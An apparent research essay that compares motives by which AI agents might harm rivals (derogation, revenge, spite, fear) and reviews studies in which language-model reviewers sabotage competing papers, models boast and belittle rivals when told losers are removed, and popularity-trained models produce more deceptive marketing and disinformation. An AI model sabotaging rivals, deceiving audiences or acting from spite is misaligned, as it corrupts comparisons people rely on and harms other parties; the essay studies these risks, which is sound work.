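Of the four motives, do-gooder derogation does the least damage per act to the target, but it might harm a market in which customers choose between AI agents more than it harms the target. Suppose three agents do work of quality 80, 70 and 60, each rates the other two, and a customer hires the one with the highest average rating. If the ratings are honest, the customer hires the first agent. If the other two both rate it 20 points too low, its average falls to 60 and the customer hires the second. If developers also copy the agents that get hired, they will end up with more agents that undermine better ones.

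*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in simulated scientific conferences, where every agent both wrote papers and reviewed competing ones. A reviewer could sabotage a rival by scoring the rival's paper lower than it deserved. In simulations with agents that calculated their best move, sabotage reduced the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20. These agents sabotaged 10% of the time when scores had no effect on later submissions, but 61% of the time when high scores let an author submit more papers.

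In another version, language models made the decisions. Reviewers without allies sabotaged rivals in 11% to 20% of the cases where they could. Those in alliances did so in 75% to 80% of cases with DeepSeek's model and about 30% with models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Allied DeepSeek agents told to count only their own papers still sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time, compared with 12% for agents without allies. Some of this sabotage therefore goes beyond what the agents stood to gain, and looks more like the hostility to outsiders that Macé and colleagues count as spite.

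This is good evidence that competing agents can corrupt a comparison, but it doesn't show that they singled out the best papers, as derogation in the strict sense would require. They do have an incentive to target strong papers, since sabotage frees a place only if the paper would otherwise have been accepted.

Competition also makes models belittle each other in open debate. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models of the time that only one could win and that losers would be removed from the platform. On persuasive writing tasks, a combined score for boasting, alarmist language, flattery and belittling others rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and the factual accuracy of the models' essays fell by about half. Adding a neutral judge who commented on the work lowered the score to 0.71. Boasting increased more than attacks on rivals did. The prompt had told the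 models that they were in a zero-sum contest, so the results don't show how they would behave outside one.

Training for popularity may have a more lasting effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Attacking a better rival is a different behavior, but a model that has learned to lie to an audience for approval may not need much further training to do it.

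There is also evidence that models can judge each other fairly. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents answered questions and scored each other's answers. The scores agreed well with the agents' accuracy, although knowing whose answer it was affected them. Buyers can also measure quality themselves or use judges who aren't competing. Because these remedies are simple, derogation is hard to rank as the most worrying motive overall.

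But they work only if someone looks for the problem. A model tested alone has nobody to resent. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) warns that some harmful patterns may stay invisible unless researchers study agents in groups. Capability benchmarks and safety evaluations won't fill the gap either. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), they don't measure the dispositions that models bring to strategic games.

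### A team, a market and a standoff

Which motive is most worrying depends on where the agent works. The rankings below are judgements, since no experiment has compared all four motives in these settings.

In a team that works on the same project for months, revenge is the main concern. Mistakes are inevitable, the agents know who criticised or overruled them, and they have many chances to respond. The closest human evidence comes from Denant-Boemont and colleagues, who found that contributions dropped when players learned who had fined them. A spiteful agent would be harder to work with than a vengeful one, but it would probably cause trouble from the start, and the team's owner could replace it. Derogation matters mainly if the owner gives credit to individual agents. Unless the owner plans to drop an agent, fear should matter least, because disabling a colleague also stops the work.

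In a market for agents, do-gooder derogation becomes the most worrying motive. It harms the agents that customers should choose and distorts the ratings that customers would use to detect the harm. Revenge comes second, because an agent can answer a bad review with a bad review of its own. Spite would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since an agent can benefit from any rival's loss. Sellers of agents could reduce all three by preventing competing agents from rating one another.

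In a standoff where either side could destroy the other, the most worrying motives are fear and spite. Fear is more likely to start the conflict, because it can affect any agent that has something to lose, but it is also easier to remedy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In the dispute over 100 units, D and A could agree to draw lots for the whole amount instead of fighting and destroying part of it. Each would still have an even chance of winning, and their average payoff would rise from 30 to 50.

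A frightened agent should welcome this agreement if it trusts the other side to keep it. A spiteful agent with an s of 1 gains nothing from it, because its rival's average payoff also rises by 20, and an agent with a higher s would rather fight. That may be why the organisation works on both problems. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) calls these agreements one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, and reports that its experimental research will now concentrate on malevolent personas, the harmful characters that a model can take on.

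Whether spite or fear is worse in a standoff then depends on how bad the outcomes can get. An agent that attacks out of fear has no reason to continue once the threat is gone, while a spiteful one may go on harming people it has already defeated. If fear is ten times as likely to start a conflict, spite is the greater danger only if its conflicts end more than ten times as badly. Someone who thinks nothing could be much worse than human extinction should worry more about fear. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks deliberate cruelty by a powerful AI could be significantly worse than extinction, so it gives priority to spite.
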